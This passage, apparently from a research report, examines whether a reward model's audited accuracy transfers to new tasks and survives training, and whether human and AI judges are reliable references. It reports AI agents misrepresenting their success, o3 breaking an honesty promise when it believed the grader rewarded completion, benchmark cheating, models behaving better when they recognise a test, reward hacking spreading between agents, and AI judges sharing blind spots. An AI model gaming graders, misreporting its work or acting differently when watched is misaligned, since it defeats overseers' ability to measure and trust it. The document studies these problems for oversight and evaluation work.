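The same can happen with the company's reward model. Suppose a truth-predicting model and an approval-predicting model each have an error rate of 6 per cent on advice, where people judge well. Suppose also that in 4,000 of the 50,000 pairs of reports, the report that looks better to a reader is worse because it omits a defect visible only on close study of the photographs. The truth-predicting model still makes about 3,000 mistakes. The approval-predicting model chooses the better-looking report in 94 per cent of the 4,000 pairs, which adds 3,760 mistakes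 to the 2,760 it makes elsewhere and brings its error rate to 13 per cent.

Adding more held-out tasks won't distinguish the two models if people judge those tasks well too. If the annotators make mistakes, the wrong model scores higher. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator copies people's mistakes, so it matches imperfect labels better than a direct translator does. A company that chose whichever reward model scored higher on advice could end up with the one that predicts approval.

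Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that ordinary training would produce a direct translator, but they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the prediction model's internal state. A human simulator can earn this reward without answering more truthfully by using that state as a random seed to choose among the situations that fit the video.

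### Regularities in real shifts

Defenders of transfer can accept all these proofs and still object that the proofs cover every conceivable shift, including one where surveyors always prefer the worse report. Surveyors and homeowners speak the same language and share many ideas about what makes a good answer. If real shifts tend to follow a pattern, a tester can use it to predict accuracy.

Agreement-on-the-line is one of the best-studied patterns. Researchers had already noticed that when many classifiers' accuracies on shifted data are plotted against their accuracies on the original data, the points often fall close to a straight line. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern for agreement, the rate at which two neural networks give the same answer, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels,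 so the company could use it as follows.

1. Train several reward models and measure how accurate each is on labelled advice.
2. For every two models, measure how often they make the same choice on advice and on reports.
3. Convert all the percentages with the probit function, which gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. For example, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 94 per cent becomes 1.55.
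4. Fit a straight line that predicts agreement on reports from agreement on advice. If the points don't lie close to a line, don't trust the method.
5. Apply the line to the chosen reward model's accuracy on advice.

Suppose two models agree on 92 per cent of advice pairs and 86 per cent of report pairs, another two agree on 85 per cent of advice pairs and 77 per cent of report pairs, and the other pairs of models fall on the same line. On a probit scale, the line has a slope of 0.93 and an intercept of −0.22. For a reward model that is 94 per cent accurate on advice, the line predicts 89 per cent accuracy on reports (1.22 on the probit scale), which leaves a predicted error of 11 per cent, just above the bar.

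Baek and colleagues tested a refined version on image classifiers. On eight shifts where agreement followed a line, its average prediction error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points. The error was about 5 points on two shifts where agreement did not follow a line, tissue images from different hospitals and photographs from wildlife cameras. The check in step 4 would have warned the user in both cases. Average Thresholded Confidence, which has no such check, had an average error of about 12 points on both.

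The check is not completely reliable. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of a standard image test, the agreement points lay almost perfectly on a line, but that line and the accuracy line had different slopes. The predictions were off by 3.9 percentage points on average, nearly the whole 4-point gap between the company's 6 per cent error on advice and its 10 per cent limit.

Later tests found more failures. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for ranking trained models by accuracy without using labels, on 29 shifted datasets. The agreement method's rank correlation with true accuracy was above 0.7 on 20 of the 29, including both text datasets, but it was −0.64 on the tissue images and −0.53 on chest X-rays. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) also lists SearchQA, a question-answering dataset, among the cases where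 accuracies don't follow a line.

Shortcuts appear to cause many of the failures. In one dataset of faces, most blond people are women, so models learn to use sex as a clue to hair colour and confidently misclassify blond men. Every method did poorly there, but the methods worked much better when Yu and colleagues tested subgroups without a strong misleading clue. They also suggest that the methods did well on one set of photographs with varied backgrounds because most of its shift was covariate shift.

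Noisy labels can even reverse the usual pattern, in which models that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models to classify satellite images, using data with many wrong labels and a misleading link between region and image type. Among the models that had memorised the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on the original data had lower accuracy on the shifted data. Models that had not memorised the labels still showed the usual positive relationship, though it was weaker. In a simpler simulation, more training data made accuracy on the shifted data worse. Preference data contain plenty of noise, so a company that relies on this method should stop training its reward models before they memorise their labels.

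Agreement is also the same in the matching world and the reversed world, because surveyors' opinions don't affect it, so the line predicts 89 per cent accuracy in both. The line's good record is evidence that reversals have been rare in the datasets researchers have studied, most of which contain images with fixed categories. Blurring a photograph of a cat doesn't change its correct label, but whether an answer about a crack is good may depend on who is judging.

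### Which assumptions the company can check

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) lists several assumptions that permit error bounds, and notes that every method built on such an assumption fails in some setting. Unlabelled reports can sometimes show that an assumption is false, but not that it is true.

The company can test the label-shift assumption behind the 28 per cent estimate by using three confidence bins. If the assumption holds and 65 per cent of report pairs are in the top bin, about 23 per cent should be in the middle bin and 12 per cent in the lowest. The actual figures are 22 and 13 per cent. The advice data include only 120 mistakes, so sampling error could easily explain the difference, and the test doesn't rule out label shift. The test could never rule out the rival assumption, that confidence has the same relation to accuracy on both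 tasks, because that assumption is compatible with any mix of confidence levels.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, make an assumption between these two. They allow the labels and a few features to change together, provided that the other features keep the same distribution given the label and those few features. For example, the rate at which customers cancel a service might rise in some states and fall in others, while the customers who cancel in each state look the same as before. They proved that unlabelled data can then identify the shift if the unchanged features differ enough between labels. On real datasets, their method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66 per cent. Inspection reports differ from advice in length, format, vocabulary and subject, so the assumption that only a few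 features changed would be hard to defend.

| Assumption | What unlabelled reports can test | What requires surveyors |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Whether the advice includes similar inputs | Whether the right choices are the same |
| Label shift | Whether some mix of the source patterns matches the reports | Whether mistakes on reports look like mistakes on advice |
| A few features and the labels shift | Whether such a change could produce the reports | Whether the other features really kept their relation to the labels |
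| Small λ | Nothing about the error on reports | Whether one model can do well on both tasks |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Whether agreement follows a line | Whether accuracy follows the same line |

A failed correction doesn't prove concept shift either. Afrin and Shihab point out that reweighting source data can also fail because the tasks don't overlap, the estimated weights are wrong, or the sample is too small.

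### Evidence that could change minds

The data are equally likely in the matching and reversed worlds, so by Bayes' rule they can't change the odds between the two. An advocate of transfer only has to argue that the reversed world is unlikely, but the data can't support that argument. If the company starts by putting the chance that the reward model would be over the limit by surveyors' standards at 20 per cent, and both possibilities fit its data equally well, the chance will still be 20 per cent after a million more judgements of advice.

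Sceptics also assume that the audited pairs are typical of the batch. The company can make this true by drawing the pairs at random, but it can't randomly decide which tasks have labels.

A record of successful predictions on expert tasks would strengthen the case for transfer. Researchers could choose tasks that nobody has judged, publish a predicted error rate for each, and then pay experts to label a sample. After 19 such tasks, the company could add the largest underestimate to its own prediction. If inspection reports were exchangeable with those tasks, the sum would be a 95 per cent upper bound on the reward model's error rate, apart from sampling error. With a predicted error of 7 per cent, the reward model would pass only if no underestimate had exceeded 3 points. A few large prediction errors on tasks where agreement closely followed a straight line would support the sceptics.

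To tell whether a model predicts the truth or human approval, we need cases where people often judge wrongly but the truth is known from another source. The tests described earlier had mixed results. A label-free method did well on bloggers' gender, but most such methods did badly on political claims.

Afrin and Shihab compared corrections to AI judges based on source-task labels with corrections based on a few target-task labels. They tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, summarising and programming. The difference in accuracy between two tasks did not reliably predict whether a calibration fitted on one would work on the other. A two-parameter correction fitted on source-task labels had a "harm rate" of 34 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a one-parameter correction fitted on 16 target-task labels. Some of the improvement may come from the simpler formula rather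 than the target-task labels, and each task had only 40 questions. Sixteen judgements are also too few to certify the company's reward model.

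## Does measured accuracy survive training against the reward?

Suppose surveyors judge 200 random pairs of inspection reports and the reward model passes with 12 errors. The certificate covers the reports that the policy writes today, but the company wants to use the reward model to get better ones, either by keeping the highest-scoring of several drafts or by training the policy to score higher. Both methods favour reports that the reward model overrates, so the error rate may rise above the 6% that surveyors measured. Advocates of certification disagree about how fast this happens and whether anyone can limit it in advance.

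### How selection multiplies a rare flaw

Say 1 per cent of the policy's reports have a flaw that makes them bad but earns them the top score. With best-of-N selection, the company keeps a flawed report whenever at least one of the N drafts has the flaw. The probability of this is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

The last column of the table gives the reward model's error rate on pairs of reports chosen in the same way, assuming that the model is wrong on every pair with one flawed and one sound report and on 4 per cent of other pairs.

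| Drafts per report | Flawed reports | Error rate on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 11.3% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 28.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 48.6% |
| 460 | 99.0% | 5.9% |

The reward model meets the 10 per cent bar on single drafts but fails it with only four drafts per report. The audit would give little warning, because about 4 of its 200 pairs would contain one flawed and one sound report, and the surveyors might not notice that the errors on those pairs had the same cause.

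With 460 drafts, nearly every report is bad, but the error rate on pairs is back to 5.9 per cent because both reports in a pair usually have the flaw. The reward model would therefore pass a later audit that compared new reports only with each other.

A flaw rate of 1 per cent is plausible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that AI agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of 8,600 real programming sessions. If 2 per cent of reports had a flaw that earned them the top score, best-of-16 selection would pick a flawed report 28 per cent of the time.

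Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. The usual objective, as Razin and colleagues write it, is the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Under the policy that maximises this objective, each report's probability is its original probability times exp(reward / λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If 1 per cent of reports are flawed at the start, all sound reports have the same score, and flawed ones score 4.6 times λ higher, the odds of a flaw rise about 99-fold and half the reports are flawed. If the difference is 9.2 times λ, 99 per cent are flawed.

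All this assumes that the reward model's errors have a common cause. The policy can't learn a consistent pattern from scattered errors, which may be why Luo and colleagues could flip half of their predicted rewards at random and lose only a point of performance. Either kind of error could produce a rate of 6 per cent, so a certificate that includes only the rate doesn't distinguish them.

### Overoptimisation curves

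In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model play the part of the human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The true score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-N selection, they fitted the gain in true score with

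gain = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α / 2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is at most about ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for 16 drafts. If 16 drafts happened to be the peak, the whole gain would be gone at about 4,200. A company can't read off its own peak in this way, because fitting α and β requires true scores.

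Later work found the same pattern where the ground truth did not come from another model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used a public reward model called OASST to select the highest-scoring of N answers to school mathematics problems. As N grew, accuracy improved at first and then declined, even though the selected answers had high reward scores.

### A bound on regret

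Huang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much best-of-N selection can lose. Their result concerns regret, which is the average true quality of some better policy's outputs minus that of the outputs selected. Applied to reports on one building, with true quality and reward scores both between 0 and R, the bound uses two quantities:

- ε² is the average squared difference between a report's reward score and its true quality, over the drafts that the policy writes before any selection.
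- C is the coverage coefficient. For each report the better policy writes, divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the company's policy, then average over the better policy's reports. C is large if the company's policy rarely writes what the better one writes.

Apart from constant factors, and provided that N is large enough relative to C, the bound is

regret ≤ R × C × log(R / ε) / N + ε√N

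The first term shrinks as N grows, because more drafts make it likelier that at least one is good. The second grows with N and represents overoptimisation. Its form follows from three steps:

1. The company can select a report only if it is among the N drafts, so its chance of selection is at most N times its chance of being any one draft.
2. The average squared error on selected reports is therefore at most N × ε².
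3. An average error can't exceed the square root of the average squared error, so reward scores overstate the quality of selected reports by at most ε√N on average.

If the flawed reports in the example have a true quality of 0 and a score of 1, and every other score is exact, then ε² is 0.01 and ε is 0.1. With 16 drafts, the third step allows an overstatement of up to 0.4, while the actual overstatement is 0.15. With 100 drafts, it allows up to 1.0, the entire scale, while the actual overstatement is 0.63.

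No method of selecting reports can eliminate the problem. Huang and colleagues proved that for any selection method, and any coverage coefficient C from 16 up to the largest the policy allows, there are cases where the regret is at least ¼ × ε × √C. If ε is 0.1 and C is 100, this minimum is a quarter of the scale. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a related result for reinforcement learning in 2024. A low enough error on a given data distribution guarantees low regret, but for any fixed error, however small, there are distributions on which a reward model with that error can produce a policy with high regret.

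### Using the bound as a certificate

The audit the company has paid for doesn't measure ε. Surveyors judged which of two reports was better, but the bound requires the true quality of each report on the same scale as the reward score. To measure ε, they would have to grade reports individually, and the company would have to set the arbitrary offset in the reward model's scores.

Coverage is easier. If the company compares its selected reports with the best tenth of those its policy already writes, C is 10 by definition. No report is more than ten times as likely under the better policy than under the current one, and for such cases Huang and colleagues prove a stronger regret bound, whose first term is R × exp(−N / 10). If the unknown constants are 1 and ε is 0.1, the bound never falls below 0.58, which is too high to be useful. If ε is 0.01, the bound is about 0.08 with 50 drafts, which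 might be good enough.

But an ε of 0.01 is hard to establish. If one report in 10,000 had the worst possible score error, that alone would bring ε to 0.01, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 30,000 judgements with no such error. The company would also have to work out the theorem's unspecified constants.

The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, with C comparing the trained policy with the audited one. Scores then overstate quality by at most ε√C on average. The company owns both policies, so it can compute the probabilities without surveyors. But C is at least the exponential of the KL divergence, so a divergence of 10 makes C at least 22,000. To limit the overstatement to 0.1, the company would need an ε below 0.0007.

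These are worst-case results, and the inspection company's reward model may do far better. Training against it won't necessarily go wrong, but a low average error before training isn't enough to certify the policy afterwards.

### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

A reward model could keep its certified accuracy throughout training and still train the policy slowly if its scores have low variance. Razin and colleagues also proved that, for any starting policy, there is an almost completely inaccurate reward model that improves true quality much faster than some perfectly accurate one.

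The inaccurate model ranks at most 2 / n of pairs correctly, where n is the number of possible outputs, but training against such a model can still be useful. For example, a reward model could rank the best of 1,000 possible reports first and the other 999 in reverse order. It would be right on the 999 pairs that include the best report and wrong on the other 498,501, for an accuracy of 0.2 per cent. If it also gave the best report a much higher score than the rest, training would move the policy towards that report.

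Variance measures this separation. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn from the policy:

variance = ½ × average of [r(A) − r(B)]²

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so a company comparing the variance of two reward models has to put their scores on a common scale first. It can do both the rescaling and the comparison without human labels.

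Low reward variance also helps by limiting how fast the average of any quantity, including the share of flawed reports, can rise during training. It slows both learning and exploitation of the reward, so slow training is not evidence that a reward model is unsafe.

The result about accurate and inaccurate reward models assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible output. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Sometimes a policy did better when trained on an imperfect reward model with high variance than on the true reward.

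### Do policies learn to please the grader?

Policies trained by reinforcement learning can learn to exploit the automated graders that score them, and the US standards agency NIST advises developers to design training tasks with this in mind. Whether more training makes policies more likely to exploit their graders matters for certification.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that it can. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model is hard to identify, because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader and the developer want the same thing. The team therefore made the two disagree:

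1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developer or users prefer the opposite. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies hold opposite beliefs about what the grader wants.
3. Give both copies the same tasks. The more their behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

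The documents need to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and those of users. In early trials they described only the grader's, so a model that changed its behaviour might have inferred that users wanted the same thing. The team also tested the method on three models that it had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please.

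They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at successive points in reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24 per cent if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. On 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed little.

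This is direct evidence about training because it comes from comparing versions of one model, o3. But o3 is no longer a leading model, and the versions tested had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment in which a good test result failed to carry over. An algorithm searched for the reward function that best helped simple simulated agents learn a task. When the experimenters added a shortcut that had not existed during the search, agents trained on the selected reward did worse than agents trained on the task alone.

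### Evidence that newer models cheat less

Results published in December 2026 suggest that developers have made progress in reducing cheating by AI agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0 and 18.6 per cent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 per cent of the time.

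The strongest models cheat at rates near 1 per cent, which suggests that heavy training does not inevitably produce cheating. A certificate for a policy that rarely cheats might remain largely valid during training. But the tests compare finished models, so they don't show how reinforcement learning changed any one of them or whether a reward model stayed accurate throughout.

The test set is also small. According to Faisal, it has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model that never cheated in 25 randomly drawn scenarios could still be prone to cheating in up to 11 per cent of scenarios, at 95 per cent confidence. Selection can also raise a low cheating rate. If a policy cheats 0.8 per cent of the time and every cheat gets the top score, best-of-16 selection picks a cheat 12 per cent of the time.

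Other tests gave less reassuring results. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent across 13 models on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents chains of tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

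Some models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice studied one task over a couple of days and calls the findings tentative. If the effect is general, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test is weak evidence of a low rate in ordinary use.

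Cheating rates also depend on what agents see other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with more than 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a fresh problem with an empty shared record, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no one else's work. A rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be far too low for agents that read each other's submissions.

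### Limiting optimisation

Since nobody can yet guarantee that a certificate will still hold after training, a cautious company can limit how far the policy moves from the one it audited. For example, best-of-4 sampling makes no report more than four times as likely, so a flaw in 1 per cent of drafts can affect at most 4 per cent of selected reports, however highly the reward model scores the flawed drafts.

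Huang and colleagues designed a selection method that sets such a limit however many drafts the policy writes. It picks drafts at random, with a probability that rises in proportion to how far each score exceeds a threshold, instead of always taking the highest-scoring draft. A parameter β sets how strongly it favours high scores. With scores between 0 and 1, an average score above 0.1 and β = 0.1, selection makes no report more than about ten times as likely. In the example, at most about 10 per cent of selected reports would have the flaw, compared with 63 per cent for best-of-100. On the mathematics problems, accuracy under this method levelled off instead of falling.

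Developers sometimes take the blunter step of pausing training. According to the commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning after examining what its models were learning from the training data.

Limiting how much training can change the distribution of reports reduces the damage but rarely preserves the certificate. If training makes no report more than k times as likely, the error rate on pairs can rise by a factor of up to k². The company's audit put the rate at no more than 9.5 per cent, so it supports the 10 per cent bar only while k is below 1.026, which almost any useful amount of training exceeds.

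### Re-auditing and expiry

The company therefore needs fresh evidence as the policy changes. At set points, it can pause training, have the current policy write new reports, and send surveyors a random sample.

The sample should include pairs of new reports, to measure the reward model's current error rate. It should also pair new reports with reports from the originally audited policy on the same buildings, to show whether quality has improved. If the reward model prefers the new report in 90 per cent of these mixed pairs and surveyors prefer it in only 55 per cent, most of the apparent gain is overoptimisation. The mixed pairs would detect the case in the table where 99 per cent of reports have the same flaw.

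Scheduling audits by KL divergence is better than scheduling them by date, because a policy can change more in a day of intensive training than in a quiet month. The company can compute the divergence without labels and re-audit whenever it has grown by a fixed amount. If an audit fails, the company goes back to the last version that passed. With ten planned audits, the 5 per cent risk of a false pass would have to be split across them, which raises the minimum sample for each audit, assuming no errors, from 29 pairs to 51.

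Surveyors should judge reports from the policy's ordinary work, chosen only after they were written. A policy that behaves better when tested then cannot tell which reports the surveyors will see.

The certificate itself should state when it lapses. For the inspection company, it could name:

- the exact versions of the reward model and the policy
- the largest number of drafts per report, and the largest KL divergence from the audited policy
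- the kinds of building covered, and whether the policy can see other reports or their scores while it writes
- a number of reports after which the certificate expires even if nothing else has changed.

This certifies only a series of snapshots, and the policy may get worse between them. More frequent audits shorten the gaps but take more of the surveyors' time, which the company wanted a reward model to save.

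### What would settle the question

Researchers could test how long certificates last by taking reward models that had passed an audit on a policy's outputs, training the policy against them in stages, and buying human judgements of fresh outputs at each stage. If 59 randomly chosen combinations of task, policy and reward model all stayed within their bars up to a given KL divergence, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than 5 per cent of similar combinations would fail before that point. Developers could use that divergence as an expiry limit. If many combinations failed after only slight training, a certificate would be useful for scoring finished reports but not for training the policy that writes them.

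To help settle the dispute about reward-seeking, developers could repeat the test of conflicting beliefs on versions of current models saved throughout training, including the usual safety training. If the gap stayed small, that would support the optimistic reading of the low cheating rates. If it grew as it did in o3 while measured cheating stayed near 1 per cent, that would suggest the models had learned what graders look for.

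## Can human auditors and AI judges be trusted as the reference?

Re-auditing a reward model throughout training helps only if the auditors are right. The company's surveyors counted 12 errors in 200 pairs of inspection reports, meaning 12 pairs where the reward model disagreed with their verdict. The surveyors may be wrong about some of those 12, and both they and the reward model may be wrong about some of the other 188.

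Suppose the reward model is wrong on 6 per cent of pairs, and surveyors make random slips on 5 per cent, unrelated to the model's mistakes. They then disagree on

0.06 × 0.95 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 10.4 per cent

of pairs, so a good reward model will probably fail its audit. Random slips cost the company money, but they make a reward model look worse than it is, which is the safer direction.

Mistakes that surveyors share with the model have the opposite effect. The approval-predicting reward model in the earlier example had a true error rate of 13 per cent, because in 4,000 of the 50,000 pairs the better-looking report omitted a defect. If surveyors skim the photographs and also prefer the better-looking report in those pairs, they disagree with the model on only 6 per cent of pairs, and the model passes.

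Some defenders of audits reply that a good report is one that competent surveyors prefer, which means surveyors can be inconsistent but not collectively mistaken. A company that cares whether the roof leaks can't accept this definition and has to ask how accurate its surveyors are.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

AI judges are cheap enough to run in panels, and under some conditions their agreement reveals their accuracy without any human labels. Suppose two judges say which report in each pair is better, and each answer is right half the time. Both judges have accuracy p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

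agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

p = ½ × [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)]

If two equally accurate judges make independent errors and agree on 68 per cent of pairs, each is either 80 or 20 per cent accurate. To conclude that the figure is 80 per cent, the user also has to assume that the judges do better than guessing.

With three judges, the rates at which they agree are enough to work out each judge's accuracy, even if the accuracies differ. Let s be 2p − 1 for each judge, where p is the judge's accuracy. If each judge is equally accurate whichever report is better, then for any two judges 2 × agreement − 1 equals the product of their values of s. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so s for judge 1 is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24), or 0.8, and its accuracy is 90 per cent. The same calculation gives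 80 per cent for judge 2 and 70 per cent for judge 3.

The general version is the Dawid–Skene model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 to deal with errors in patients' records. It allows any number of possible answers and gives each judge a separate error rate for each right answer. A standard way to fit it is as follows.

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the right answer.
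2. Estimate each judge's error rates as if those guesses were correct.
3. Use the error rates to recompute the probability of each answer, so that more reliable judges count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The company could put the resulting error rates into the Rogan–Gladen correction and produce an estimate without paying a surveyor at all.

### When the judges share a blind spot

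The method fails if the judges' errors are not independent. If every judge is wrong on the same 20 per cent of pairs and right on the rest, they always agree, and the formula puts their accuracy at 100 per cent instead of 80.

A smaller blind spot is harder to notice. Suppose the judges have the same blind spot on 10 per cent of pairs and are independently right 90 per cent of the time on the rest. They agree on 83.8 per cent of pairs, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 91 per cent, although their true accuracy is only 81 per cent. A larger panel doesn't help if the new judges share the blind spot, because any two judges still agree 83.8 per cent of the time.

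Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far real language models depart from independence. Their measure is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA calculates observed agreement by multiplying the probabilities that two models give to each answer, adding up the products, and averaging over the questions. Chance agreement is how often the models would agree, given their accuracy, if their errors were independent. For two judges who are each 80 per cent accurate on yes-or-no questions, it is 68 per cent, as in the example. If the judges' observed agreement is 84 per cent, CAPA is 0.5.

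The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, so the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised CAPA only slightly. A company that replaces weak judges with strong ones therefore gets more accurate judges but probably a less independent panel.

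Similar mistakes also affect judges' marks. Nine models marked free-text answers without seeing the correct ones, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the analysis allowed for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51 per cent against 41.

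These models are a few generations old, and the evidence is correlational. CAPA also can't fix the Dawid–Skene approach on inspection reports, because calculating chance agreement requires the judges' accuracy, which is what the company was trying to find.

Judges can also share a general leniency. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most accepted nearly all of it, whether or not it was correct, so a majority vote among such judges will too. A regression model fitted to some human annotations had a smaller maximum error than any of the methods that combined the judges' votes.

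### Two frontier models and two humans

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) compared five newer AI judges with two human raters on the same 90 astronomy research questions. All seven read each question with the abstracts of later papers, then decided whether those papers had answered the question, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or not addressed it. The human raters were a professional annotation team and a non-expert who had built one of the systems that wrote the questions, but who did not know which questions came from his system.

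Mao measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which has the same form as CAPA but estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Raters compared | κ |
|---|---|
| The two human raters | 0.17 |
| The professional team and each of the five models | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| The non-expert and each of the five models | −0.03 to 0.10 |
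| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

A developer who validated one frontier model against the other would have reported a reliability of 0.60, about three times what either model achieved against the professionals. With 90 questions, sampling error means that reliability against the professionals could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.3, which is still far below 0.60.

The gap doesn't prove that the two models share mistakes, because nobody knows the right labels. Mao blames the labels, arguing that the instructions left too much room for opinion about when a question counts as answered. The low agreement rate between humans also comes from a single pair of raters with very different backgrounds, so it is a poor guide to how often two surveyors would agree. Mao advises measuring agreement between humans before scoring any judge against them. The company could do this by giving the same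 50 pairs to two surveyors separately.

Three judges disagreed widely about how many questions later papers had answered, but none reversed the order of the systems Mao compared. Such judgments can help in choosing between reward models, but not in certifying one, which requires a reliable absolute rate.

Mao also tested GPT-4.1 by giving it papers retrieved for a different question. In 20 per cent of cases it still reported that the papers engaged with the original question, compared with 74 per cent when it had the right papers. The company can run a similar check without surveyors by giving an AI judge photographs of another house and counting how often it still rates the report as accurate.

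### Giving the judge a correct answer

An AI judge doesn't have to work from its own knowledge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each, and added 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators marked every answer, and an answer with any mistake counted as wrong. The researchers then gave AI judges pairs of one right and one wrong answer and measured their agreement with the experts.

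The table separates the questions that the judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The figures are values of κ.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
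| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, the judges were reliable only on questions they could answer themselves. Giving them an expert's answer closed most of the gap in reliability between those questions and the ones they couldn't answer. Newer models can answer more of these questions, but they are likely to be unreliable judges of any task that is too hard for them.

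The reference has to be correct, but a human doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges grading single answers reached a κ of 0.69 with the experts' references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified. With subtly wrong references, κ fell to 0.21, below the 0.46 they reached with no reference. The team also found a wrong result or faulty reasoning in 15 of the GPT-4 reference answers that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions.

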